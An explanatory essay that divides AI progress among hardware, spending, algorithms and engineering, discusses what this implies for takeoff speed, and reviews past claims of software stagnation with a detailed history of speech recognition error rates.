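# Algorithms, Hardware and Engineering as Sources of AI Progress, and What They Imply for Takeoff Speed

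## What the sources of AI progress are, and why takeoff speed depends on them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve because chips deliver more calculation per dollar, developers spend more on chips, researchers find methods that get more out of each calculation, and the data and engineering behind the systems get better. Dividing the improvement among these sources resembles the way economists divide a country's growth among labour, capital and technology. The division matters mainly because it affects forecasts of how fast AI would advance once AI systems carry out AI research themselves.

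In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* listed algorithmic innovation, data and computing power as the factors behind AI's advance. OpenAI measured only computing power, because the other factors are hard to track. Later work has divided the growth in computing power into the part that comes from falling prices and the part that comes from developers spending more.

### The sources one by one

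Almost all the measurements concern training, when a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit a large body of examples. A model's *training compute* is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as additions and multiplications, used to train it.

*Hardware price-performance* is the amount of computation a dollar buys. Nvidia's GB300, a recent AI chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, estimates that performance per dollar rose about 37-fold. *Spending* is the number of dollars that go into computation. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. The tripling came from spending on construction, and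 more efficient chips account for the rest of the growth.

Chip speed is a poor guide to which of these sources is at work. Epoch AI found that the training compute of the largest models had grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of a training run 1.53-fold, and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. The growth in chip speed reflects both better price-performance and higher spending per chip. A GB300 is 200 times as fast as a P100 but costs 5.5 times as much, and that 5.5-fold increase counts as spending. Extra chips and longer runs also count as spending, since both add to the bill.

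*Algorithmic progress* occurs when better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. One example is the Transformer, the neural-network design used in today's language models. OpenAI calculated that it surpassed an earlier design, seq2seq, on a test of English-to-French translation with 61 times less training compute. OpenAI dates the two designs three years apart.

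Better data can have the same effect. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that a model trained on textbook-quality text needs a much smaller dataset. From outside, this gain looks the same as one from a better method, and most published figures do not separate the two. For that reason Anson Ho, the paper's first author, now thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer. Ho wrote this in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter, which carries its writers' opinions rather than the institute's. The wider term, *software progress*, covers better algorithms, data, tools and post-training (the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or a reasoner).

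*Engineering* makes a given method run well on given machines. In a Transformer's attention step, the model relates each word of a passage to the others, and the chip spends much of this step moving numbers between slow and fast memory. FlashAttention, a program for this step, produces the same output with fewer transfers, so the run finishes sooner even though the number of operations hardly changes.

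Engineering is the hardest of the sources to measure separately. It lets the same chips complete more operations in a day, so a count of FLOP records its benefit as extra training compute and credits it to hardware. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computation needed to match ResNet-50, a 2015 image classifier, had fallen tenfold, while entrants in a public contest had cut the dollar cost of matching it by a factor of 184. The dollar figure combines better methods with cheaper chips, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of each chip's capacity. Epoch AI found that utilization of chip capacity grew about 1.1-fold a year, but among only 22 models, and left it out of its breakdown. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that keeping chips busy gets harder as they get faster and work in larger groups, so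 it takes a good deal of engineering just to keep utilization flat.

### From Moore's law to total compute

The older debate set algorithms against Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This was a fair comparison until 2012, because the compute used to train prominent learning systems had grown at about the same rate. OpenAI found that this compute doubled roughly every two years from 1959 to 2012, and every 3.4 months after that. The growth sped up because researchers had learned to use many chips in parallel and their employers were paying for them, not because chips were improving faster.

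Whether the contribution from algorithms looks large therefore depends on whether it is compared with Moore's law or with total growth in compute. Hernandez and Brown reported that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the boom in neural networks, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, while Moore's law would have yielded a factor of 11. But the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Ho and colleagues found that algorithms for language models improved substantially faster than Moore's law, but that growth in compute contributed more to performance. Both can be true because most of the growth in compute came from higher spending rather than better hardware.

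### Effective compute and how to divide it

To put hardware and software on one scale, researchers use *effective compute*:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute, or *E* = *A* × *C*

*A* equals 1 in some base year and rises as methods improve. If today's methods need a third of the computation that the base year's methods would need for the same result, *A* is 3. OpenAI compares the adjustment to correcting for inflation, because a unit of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012, much as a dollar buys different amounts in different years.

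To illustrate the division with round numbers, suppose training compute grows 4-fold a year (Epoch AI's figure is 4.2). Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year, which is close to Ho and colleagues' finding that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year.

If we measure the contribution of algorithms to the twelvefold growth by subtraction, the answer depends on whether we count compute or algorithms first. If compute comes first, it lifts the total from 1 to 4, and algorithms then lift it from 4 to 12, which is 8 of the 11 units gained, or 73%. If algorithms come first, they lift the total from 1 to 3, which is 2 of the 11 units, or 18%. Logarithms remove this dependence on order because they turn the product into a sum, log 12 = log 4 + log 3. The share of algorithms is then log 3 / log 12, or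 about 44%, in either order.

Doublings are also the natural unit because each doubling of compute raises measured capability by about the same amount. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the relation between the two as close to log-linear over many orders of magnitude.

The other 56% comes from training compute, which grows by a factor of 4 a year. Performance per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year (Rahman 2024, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*). Growth in spending accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.1 (4 / 1.3).

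| Source | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share in log terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | 1.3× | 0.38 | 11% |
| Spending | 3.1× | 1.62 | 45% |
| Algorithms | 3× | 1.58 | 44% |
| Effective compute | 12× | 3.58 | 100% |

The table's spending figure of 3.1 is a remainder, but it is slightly above the estimate in Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, which found that the cost of training frontier models grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year over eight years. Newer inputs change the shares only a little. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models grows 5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. With the algorithmic factor left at 3, the shares become roughly 40% for algorithms, 15% for price-performance and 45% for spending. That factor of 3 is less certain than the other inputs. In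 the same newsletter post, Anson Ho gives 10 as a personal best guess for software progress as a whole, with very wide error bars. Using 10 in the original example would raise the software share from 44% to 62%.

Algorithms' share of progress depends more on whether they are compared with Moore's law or with total compute than on any of these revisions. Hernandez and Brown report a 44-fold gain from algorithms and an 11-fold gain from Moore's law, so algorithms account for 61% of the combined improvement. By mid-2018, the algorithmic gain was 25-fold and compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, which puts algorithms' share at about 20%.

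A log share measures a source's contribution while all the sources were growing together, so a 44% share doesn't mean that 44% of progress would continue without new chips. Researchers find better methods by running experiments on chips, and some methods may show their full advantage only in very large training runs.

### Takeoff speed

*Takeoff speed* is how fast AI capabilities rise as they approach and pass human level. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) describes two extremes, a fast takeoff in which it takes a month to go from significantly capable AI to billions of human-level systems, and a slow one in which it takes fifty years. To measure takeoff speed, Davidson counts the years from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that the necessary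 adjustments would be profitable and would take less than a year. The definition also depends on hardware, because there must be enough chips to run AI in place of all the workers concerned.

Davidson distinguishes how fast AI capabilities improve from how fast AI changes the world. One of his measures of the latter is the time annual economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. Regulation could delay the economic effects for decades after the capabilities arrive. But capabilities are easier to forecast, and they matter in their own right. A faster takeoff leaves less time to notice warning signs and to do safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. It also leaves less time for the technology to spread beyond its first owners.

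Takeoff speed depends on the sources of AI progress because they grow in such different ways. Chips are made in factories that depend on other factories. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, limited AI chip production in 2025. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. An AI system that designed a much better chip in an afternoon would still have to wait for it to be manufactured. Spending growth also has limits, since at 3.1-fold a year a $1 billion training run would be followed five years later by one costing more than $270 billion. A better training method, by contrast, is code that its owner can copy to every machine in the company on the day of its discovery, and the next experiment can build on it.

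Suppose the stock of chips stops growing just as AI systems take over the research. In the worked example, effective compute would then grow 3-fold a year instead of 12-fold if algorithms kept improving at their old pace. To make up the difference through software alone, the automated researchers would have to double algorithmic efficiency about 2.3 times as fast as people had. That seems a modest demand on a workforce that might consist of a great many copies working without rest. Each gain would also make the next generation of AI researchers more capable or cheaper to run, so progress could accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI can speed up its own progress without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Whether it would happen depends partly on the returns to research, or how much software improves for each increase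 in research effort.

However, the old pace might not continue without new chips. If better methods require ever larger experiments, or help only in ever larger training runs, the 3-fold figure would shrink once new chips stopped arriving. Automated research could then go no faster than construction, which is quick by the standards of heavy industry but still takes years.

People who have studied the evidence disagree about which of these futures it favours, and they hold four broad views. Some think that software has largely stagnated and hardware has driven progress, which would leave automated research with little to accelerate. Others think that algorithms have improved about as fast as hardware in many fields, but mostly in steady increments, so software contributes as much as hardware but is unlikely to produce sudden leaps. A third group accepts the large measured gains from algorithms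 but argues that they depended on growing compute and would fade without it. A fourth group thinks that software gains could lead to further software gains, even on a fixed stock of chips, and bring a fast takeoff.

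## The view that software has stagnated

People have complained for decades that computers keep getting faster while software hardly improves. This complaint conflates three claims: that programmers' productivity grows slowly, that everyday software gets bloated, and that AI algorithms have stopped improving.

The blog post *Singularity Near?* (2014) merges the claims. It notes that nearly all of the most popular programming languages dated from the 1980s and 1990s, and concludes that software has little hope of supporting superhuman AI this century. But the age of a language, while it tells us something about how programmers work, tells us almost nothing about how much computation a neural network needs to recognise a face.

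### Programmers' productivity

The classic argument about productivity is *No Silver Bullet* (1986), by Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina. Brooks predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

Brooks divided the difficulties of programming into essential and accidental ones. The essential work is to specify, design and test a structure of interlocking concepts. The accidental work is to express that structure in a programming language and fit it within a machine's limits on speed and memory. In a payroll program, for example, deciding how overtime, tax and sick leave interact is essential, and writing the decision in Cobol is accidental.

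The big gains of the past had come from removing accidental work. Most observers credited high-level languages, which spare programmers the details of the machine, with raising productivity at least fivefold. But further gains of this kind are limited by how much accidental work remains. If it fills half of a programmer's day, eliminating all of it only doubles productivity. A tenfold gain is possible only if it fills at least nine-tenths of the day, and Brooks believed that conceptual work already took up most of a programmer's time. Faster machines would not help much either, because even a tenfold speedup would leave programmers spending most of their time thinking.

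Essential work is hard to shorten because no two parts of a program are alike. When two parts are similar, programmers merge them into one, so a bigger program has more distinct parts, and the number of interactions among them grows faster than the program does. Buildings and computers, by contrast, contain many repeated elements. Brooks also thought that hardware was the anomaly and that software was progressing at a more ordinary pace. Hardware's price-performance had improved a millionfold in thirty years, doubling about every eighteen months, which no other technology had ever done.

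In a debate on Edge, a website for essays by scientists and technologists, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years and processor price-performance about every year. He based the software estimate on his own experience that teams of three or four people now did in a few months what a dozen or more had needed at least a year to do 25 years earlier. Kurzweil meant this as a rebuttal, since productivity was still growing exponentially. But at these rates, software productivity grows 3.2-fold per decade and processor price-performance grows 1,024-fold, so Kurzweil and Brooks agreed that programming lagged far behind hardware.

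In *Is Software Improving Exponentially?* (2011), Ben Goertzel, who works on an AI project called OpenCog, offered a reason to expect faster growth. He recalled that game programmers in the 1980s had to write their own algorithms and data structures, whereas by 2011 they could take them from libraries of reusable code. When a reader raised Brooks's argument in the comments, someone, apparently Goertzel, agreed that teams now spent much more of their time on essential complexity, but replied that each team can package its solution in a library for the next team to build on.

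Brooks also recognized the value of reuse, writing that selling *n* copies of a program in effect multiplies its developers' productivity by *n*. Reuse is not subject to the nine-tenths limit because it saves essential work too, though only on problems that someone has already solved. Another commenter, a working programmer, was less impressed with the tools themselves, saying that a professional could get by with the text editor Emacs in 1991 and still could in 2011.

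Slow programming holds AI back only where programming is the bottleneck. A neural network learns most of its behaviour from examples, so programmers don't have to write that behaviour line by line. Brooks's arithmetic does apply to tools for AI researchers: if coding takes half of a researcher's week, a perfect coding assistant can at most double the researcher's output. That limit would not hold for an AI system that also chose the experiments and designed the methods, because it would be doing the essential work as well.

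Brooks did not expect much help from AI. He thought speech recognition would make little difference to programmers because the hard part is "deciding what to say, not saying it". Expert systems, programs of the time that applied rules collected from human specialists, needed a specialist to begin with. A third commenter on Goertzel's post was unconvinced. The commenter argued that to rule out a large effect from AI, Brooks would have had to show that intelligent machines become harder to develop at least as fast as they speed up development, and that he never tried to show this.

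### Bloated software

In *One Half a Manifesto*, the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000) complained of a "reverse Moore's Law" in everyday software, in which programs become slower and more bloated as processors get faster and memory gets cheaper, until they have used up the gain. Around 1990, his laptop needed about an hour to index its files for searching. In 2000, a far more powerful laptop had to run overnight to do the same job.

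Lanier gave several causes. Many algorithms take more than twice as long when the problem doubles in size. If running time grows with the square of the number of files, ten times as many files take a hundred times as many steps, so a processor ten times as fast still needs ten times as long. Parts of a computer also improve at different rates, and disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks. Lanier also called software brittle. It "breaks before it bends", so small incompatibilities between old and new code cause failures, and hurried programmers leave more of these incompatibilities for their successors.

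Kurzweil answered on Edge that programs respond slowly mainly because users keep demanding more functions. He argued that faster chips would soon remove the delays if users were content with the old functions, and he invited Lanier to try a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. Kurzweil also denied that complex software must be fragile, citing the programs that land aircraft. The indexing story fits his explanation about as well as it fits Lanier's, since the newer laptop had a much larger disk to search.

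Bloat is poor evidence about algorithmic progress, because the programs Lanier compared did different amounts of work. Some software has improved enormously on fixed tasks. By one well-known estimate, software for linear programming, a mathematical method for planning, improved 43,000-fold. Lanier conceded that he was being somewhat unfair and that speech recognition and translation had improved.

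Lanier objected separately to AI, arguing that humans had given no evidence that they could write software capable of designing its own successors. Some of his colleagues hoped that a neural network would eventually grow large enough to rewrite the system it ran on. Lanier replied that in every system we know, the parts that change quickly can't change very much. Germs, for example, soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Kurzweil thought that neural networks and other self-organising methods offered a way around brittleness, because they can produce complex behaviour that their designers did not specify. He was right at least about brittleness, since a neural network usually copes with a misspelled word or a blurred picture that would defeat a program built from fixed rules.

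### The case that AI itself had stalled

Kurzweil predicted that a "singularity", in which machine intelligence surpasses human understanding, would arrive around 2045. In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed the date in *Technology Review*. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reprints parts of the exchange. Allen and Greaves argued that running existing software faster would not be enough. Machines would also need much smarter software, and people would have to understand the foundations of human cognition before they could write it.

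They expected that understanding to come slowly because of a "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that the brain's neural structure gets harder to understand as researchers learn more, because a closer look reveals more variation. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument into steps. Human-level software could come from understanding the brain, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. The complexity brake slows the first route. Copying the brain would require knowledge of how its parts behave, which researchers mostly lack. Building from scratch would depend on AI research, which did not seem to be accelerating and would face the same brake.

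Kurzweil's reply, *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), listed "software is stuck in the mud" among the criticisms he had been answering since 1999. He argued that technological progress is predictable overall even though the success of a single project is not, just as a gas is predictable even though the path of a single molecule is not. However, the aggregate measures he cited were price-performance and capacity, while Allen and Greaves doubted progress in software.

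His argument about the brain was more relevant. The brain's design has to fit in the genome, which by his estimate holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information, so most of the brain's 100 trillion or so connections must follow repeated patterns. This limits how long a description of the design needs to be, but people could still take a long time to find that description, because even short programs can be very hard to work out.

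Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that understanding is unnecessary because scanning can let people simulate systems they do not understand. AI developers mostly built systems from scratch instead, training networks on text and pictures without waiting for a theory of cognition, so the complexity brake did not slow them in the way Allen and Greaves expected. Allen and Greaves's forecast for 2045 may still prove correct, but AI Impacts judged that their evidence on the pace of progress was too qualitative to settle whether a forecast for a particular date was right.

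On an email list about general AI, in a remark that Goertzel quotes, Matt Mahoney pointed out that data compression had improved at a roughly linear rate over 14 years, as measured on the Calgary corpus, a standard collection of files, much of it text. Compression partly measures how well a program models language, because a program that predicts the next character well can store a text in less space. Linear progress means saving about the same number of bytes each year, whereas the number of transistors grows exponentially under Moore's law.

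Goertzel replied that text compression was not really one of the technologies that mattered, and that scientific computing and software libraries were. Mahoney's test was better than Goertzel thought, since language models acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict text. Goertzel also believed that software improvements could produce a singularity without better hardware, although the first systems might need huge and expensive server farms. In that scenario, hardware price-performance stays fixed but spending can rise, so a takeoff on a fixed *stock* of chips would require larger software improvements.

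Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who studies language and vision, made the most direct case for a plateau in AI. In a 2012 paper quoted by Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Davis wrote that for most tasks, even narrow ones, the best software levels off considerably below human ability, with important exceptions. In an email that Grace also quotes, he described four stages:

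1. An almost trivial method does fairly well. To work out what "it" refers to, for instance, a program can pick the most recent noun that fits, and it will be right perhaps 75% or 80% of the time.
2. A moderate amount of work brings a noticeable improvement.
3. A very large effort, with masses of data and the best statistical methods, brings a little more.
4. Researchers can only push harder on the third stage, and the returns steadily diminish.

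Davis's best example was information extraction, in which a program picks out the facts from a news story. FRUMP, a program one graduate student wrote in the 1970s, got about 40% of the facts right. Some 35 years later, after at least two decades of intensive study, the best systems scored about 65%. Davis warned that the figures were not comparable, since FRUMP was a demonstration and was never run on the later tests. He thought they still illustrated how slowly the field had moved.

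If this was the general pattern, the case for hardware as the main source of progress was strong. Researchers would have found the easy improvements early and then depended on more data and computing power.

### Percentage accuracy and log error

Whether progress appears to be slowing depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Suppose three successive versions of a speech recogniser get 20%, 10% and 5% of words wrong. Progress appears to slow when measured in percentage points, since the improvement falls from 10 points to 5, but it appears steady when measured proportionally, since the error rate halves each time.

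| Version | Error | Accuracy | Gain in accuracy | Cut in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | | |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 10 points | 50% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 5 points | 50% |

Each version makes half as many errors as the one before, so progress is steady on a log scale: the logarithm of the error rate falls by the same amount each time (0.30 in base 10). But the gain in percentage accuracy has halved, and at this rate the next version will gain only 2.5 points. Because accuracy can't rise above 100%, even steady halving of errors must eventually look like a plateau on the percentage scale.

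Neither scale is right for every purpose. Someone who corrects transcripts by hand saves 100 corrections per thousand words with the second version and only 50 more with the third, so for that person progress has slowed. For someone who needs whole sentences to be right, progress has been nearly steady. If errors occur independently, the chance of getting a ten-word sentence entirely right rises from 11% to 35% to 60%. Grace makes a similar point about translation, where a percentage point is arguably worth much more at 90% accuracy than at 30%. For predicting whether self-improvement would accelerate, she suggests measuring outputs on the same scale as inputs. Researchers usually count computing power in doublings, which favours the log scale. Even then, if the error rate halves steadily, each halving may take ten times as much computation as the last, and the scale would not show it.

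The same caution applies to Mahoney's straight line. No program can compress a file below a certain size without losing information. Suppose that limit is 500 kilobytes, and the best programs get the file down to 700, then 650, 600 and 550. The file shrinks by the same amount each time, but the excess over the limit falls by 25%, then 33%, then 50%. Since nobody knows the limit for a real text, a straight line could mean that progress was slow or that it was speeding up.

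Some of Davis's cases still show slow progress when the scale is changed, however. Taken at face value, his figures for information extraction imply that errors fell from 60% to about 35%, or by roughly 1.6% a year, which is slow on any scale. Accuracy figures that Grace collected for parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammar, also show a real slowdown. Errors fell from 23% at best in 1989 to 10% in 1992, but took another sixteen years to fall by a third, to 6.8% in 2008. The numbers are rough because the tests changed over that period, but in 2012 it was reasonable to read them as a plateau.

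### How the plateau claim has held up

Davis himself mentioned an exception, Geoffrey Hinton's recent success in an image-recognition contest. Hinton's team won the 2012 ImageNet contest with AlexNet, which made errors on about 15% of images, compared with 25% for other teams, a 40% reduction. In a 2013 email that Grace quotes, Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, wrote that the method was his own "good old" convolutional network, an established design. He credited the win to an extremely efficient program for graphics chips, a large dataset and eight months of trying out tricks.

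This account partly supports the view that hardware drives progress, since an old idea succeeded once chips were fast enough for training. But faster chips were not the only cause, and methods kept improving afterwards. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell 44-fold. Speech recognition also advanced again after the journalist Robert Fortner declared it dead in 2010.

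By 2025 and 2026 a single language model could translate, work out what a pronoun refers to and extract facts from a news story, all tasks that Davis had used to illustrate diminishing returns. Developers no longer had to improve performance on each task separately. Davis had said that laborious work at the third stage was all anyone could do "in the current state of things", which has since changed. His four stages may still describe what happens to a single approach, but they did not indicate how far the next one would go.

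Ho and colleagues found that efficiency in language models improved roughly threefold per year, which doesn't look like a plateau either. These results make it hard to argue that AI algorithms have stopped improving, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that algorithms would have improved much less if computing power had not grown so fast.

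## Speech recognition: an apparent plateau and what ended it

Speech recognition is a good test of that weaker claim. Researchers have scored their systems on recorded conversations since the 1990s, and Fortner declared the field dead in 2010. Errors then fell sharply after researchers adopted a new method that also needed far more computing power. The usual score is the *word error rate*, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, as a percentage of the words spoken.

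### Kurzweil's dictation software

Kurzweil, who had founded a speech recognition company in 1982, used speech recognition as an example in *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier on Edge. He compared a dictation package from 1985 with one on sale when he was writing, around 2001.

| | 1985 | About 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 | $50 |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 100,000 words |
| Continuous speech | No | Yes |
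| Time to adapt to a user's voice | 3 hours | 5 minutes |
| Accuracy | Relatively poor | Dramatically improved |

Kurzweil took this as evidence that the price-performance of software improves dramatically. But a program's price depends on competition as well as quality. In the 1990s, according to Speech Technology's *Speech's Price War*, three starter systems sold for under $100 each, and IBM put a smaller version of its recogniser into an operating system that cost about $150. Performance also depended on hardware, because a large vocabulary needs memory and continuous speech needs a fast processor. Kurzweil (1999) wrote in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that the technology needed a lot of speed and memory, and he credited Moore's law with making personal computers fast enough that year to recognise continuous speech.

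The accuracy row, which bears most directly on algorithms, has no numbers. Live Science's *Speech Recognition Software Finally Works* (2007) reports that Dragon NaturallySpeaking got about 75% of words right in 1997, after the user had read to it for 45 minutes, and about 95% in 2007 without that training. That is a fivefold cut in errors, though the later version also ran on much faster machines. Dictation is also easier to transcribe than conversation, because a single speaker talks into a nearby microphone and is trying to be understood by the machine.

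### Fortner's flat line

In *Rest in Peas* (2010), Robert Fortner wrote that the accuracy of speech recognition "flat-lined in 2001, before reaching human levels". It had stopped at about 80%, while people reached up to 98%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University checked again in 2006 and, by his account, found no change.

Fortner also thought that the core methods dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and that most of the other progress had come from faster computers and a growing supply of digital text. Researchers had about a million words of text in the 1980s and a trillion by 2006. After 2001, he wrote, adding data or computing power made no difference. His claim goes further than Davis's point about diminishing returns, because it implies that the inputs behind much of the earlier progress had stopped helping.

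Fortner's evidence was a chart from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran public tests of speech recognisers. The version in NIST's *Speech to Text* has separate curves for read, broadcast and conversational speech. He relied on the curve for Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which strangers discuss a set topic. A reader of the economics blog EconLog (2010) objected that this curve ended in 2002, too soon to show a plateau starting in 2001, and that another curve for conversational speech showed improvement until 2004.

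The evidence supports the objection. Fortner believed that NIST last tested conversational speech in 2002, but NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests on telephone conversations in 2002, 2003 and 2004, and on meetings until 2009. For meetings, NIST found error rates similar to those for telephone calls when each speaker had a microphone close by, but nearly twice as high with a single distant microphone.

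The choice of curve matters a great deal. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reported that the lowest error rate on broadcast news fell from 16.2% to 13.5% in one year. Kingsbury, Mangu and colleagues (2003) tested an IBM system on a mixture of voicemail, conversations and meetings, and its error rate was 32.0%.

*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo et al., 2015) gives a longer history for Switchboard. The error rate was 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000 and 15.2% in 2004. The comparison is rough because the test recordings changed, but the error rate fell about 15% a year until 2000 and about 6% a year over the next four years. Fortner's 80% accuracy matches the result for 2000, and he was right that progress had slowed, but he was wrong to call it a flat line.

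He also understated how much the methods had changed. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* (1994) attributes a several-fold drop in error rates to advances in modelling, helped by shared recordings and standard tests. Zweig's *Evolution of the Performance of Automatic Speech Recognition Algorithms* surveys improvements in pronunciation dictionaries, the features extracted from sound, classifiers, adaptation to each speaker, and ways of combining the outputs of several recognisers.

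Still, others besides Fortner expected a plateau. Roger Moore, a British speech researcher, predicted that the error rate for conversational speech would level off between 20% and 50%. That was too pessimistic for Switchboard, where IBM reached 15.2% in 2004, but more reasonable for informal talk. Levinson, in *Speech recognition technology*, had argued that small improvements to existing systems would never reach human performance and that the field needed a revolution in its thinking. But two papers he was introducing said that the gap was only a factor of ten in error rate and that small improvements would close it.

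### How the old recognisers worked

Speech recognisers of the early 2000s combined several statistical models. Saon and colleagues' 2015 system kept most of this structure, and the figures below come from it.

1. The program cuts the sound into overlapping frames of 25 milliseconds, one starting every 10 milliseconds. It reduces each frame to 13 numbers that describe how the energy is spread over low and high frequencies.
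2. A dictionary spells each word as a sequence of speech sounds. The program divides each sound into a few *states*, roughly its beginning, middle and end. A sound changes with its neighbours, so the program keeps many variants of each state, often thousands in all.
3. A *hidden Markov model* gives the probability that a speaker stays in the same state for another frame or moves on to the next. This lets the program match a word whether someone says it quickly or slowly. The model is "hidden" because the program observes only the sound and has to infer the states.
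4. A *Gaussian mixture* gives the probability that a certain state would produce the numbers in a certain frame. It adds up several bell curves, since people pronounce the same sound in different ways.
5. A *language model* gives the probability of each word after the few words before it, based on counts from a large body of text.
6. A search program looks for the most probable sentence, discarding unlikely candidates as it goes.

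In symbols, if *X* is the sound and *W* a possible sequence of words, the program looks for the *W* that maximises

*P*(*X* | *W*) × *P*(*W*)

The first factor comes from the hidden Markov model and the mixtures, and the second from the language model. The mixture for a state *s* has the form

*p*(*x* | *s*) = Σ *w*ₖ *N*(*x*; *μ*ₖ, *Σ*ₖ)

where *x* is the list of numbers for one frame, *N* is a bell curve with centre *μ*ₖ and spread *Σ*ₖ, and *w*ₖ is its weight.

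One of Fortner's examples shows how the two factors interact. The phrase "serve as the inspiration" is ten times as likely as the similar-sounding "serve as the installation". If the sound favours "installation" by five to one, the program will still write "inspiration", because the combined odds favour it by two to one. Favouring likely phrases reduces errors over many sentences, but it tends to replace rare words with common ones, and the rare words often carry the meaning. Fortner thought that statistics could not overcome this problem without a real understanding of language.

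Gaussian mixtures had a more specific weakness. Each state's bell curves are estimated only from the frames assigned to that state, so using more states leaves less data for each. Saon and colleagues recalled that with mixtures they saw no improvement beyond about 10,000 states, and they suspected this was why.

### What neural networks replaced

At first, neural networks replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. IBM's network takes in 11 neighbouring frames at once and gives a probability for each of 32,000 states. The hidden Markov model uses the probability of the sound given the state, but the network gives the probability of the state given the sound, so the program divides the network's output by how common the state is. All the states share the network's inner layers, so what the network learns from one sound can help it recognise another.

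Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, traces neural networks for speech back to 1964, and their regular use alongside hidden Markov models to the years after 1989. Hidden Markov models nevertheless remained better for large vocabularies. This changed when researchers trained networks with many layers. In 2011, a Microsoft team replaced the Gaussian mixtures with such a network, using the same training audio, and the error rate on one set of telephone calls fell from 27.4% to 18.5%.

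Developers later used neural networks in more parts of the recogniser, including the language model. According to Scaruffi, Andrew Ng's group at Stanford dropped the hidden Markov model altogether at the end of 2014.

The table shows how the record developed. CallHome is a harder set of calls, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

| Year | System | Switchboard | CallHome |
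|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Hidden Markov recogniser | 43% | |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% | |
| 2004 | IBM, Gaussian mixtures | 15.2% | |
| Before 2015 | Deep networks at several laboratories | 12–14% | 19–26% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | 14.1% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| 2022 | Best published result | 4.3% | |

Many of the early networks still had error rates in Moore's range of 20% to 50% on CallHome, but within a few years the best systems were well below it.

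The jump also looks smaller when averaged over a long period. From 2004 to 2015 errors fell by about 6% a year, the same rate as from 2000 to 2004. That average doesn't show the stall that someone working in the field in 2010 would have seen. The fastest improvement came afterwards, when errors on Switchboard fell by more than a quarter between IBM's 2015 system and Microsoft's 2016 system.

### Human parity and the latest results

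*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that Microsoft's system had caught up with professional transcribers, who got 5.9% of words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. The system did very slightly better on both.

IBM disagreed in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). Its system set a record error rate of 5.5% on Switchboard, but expert transcribers who were asked for high-quality work reached 5.1%. On CallHome, the transcribers reached 6.8% and the system 10.3%. Saon and colleagues also cite a 1997 estimate that put human error on Switchboard at about 4%. So "human parity" depended on which humans did the transcribing and how carefully they worked, and machines were still well behind careful people on informal conversation.

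Microsoft's *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) then found that people and machines mostly confused the same short words. The main exception was that the machine mixed up "uh", which marks a pause, with "uh-huh", which signals the other person to go on.

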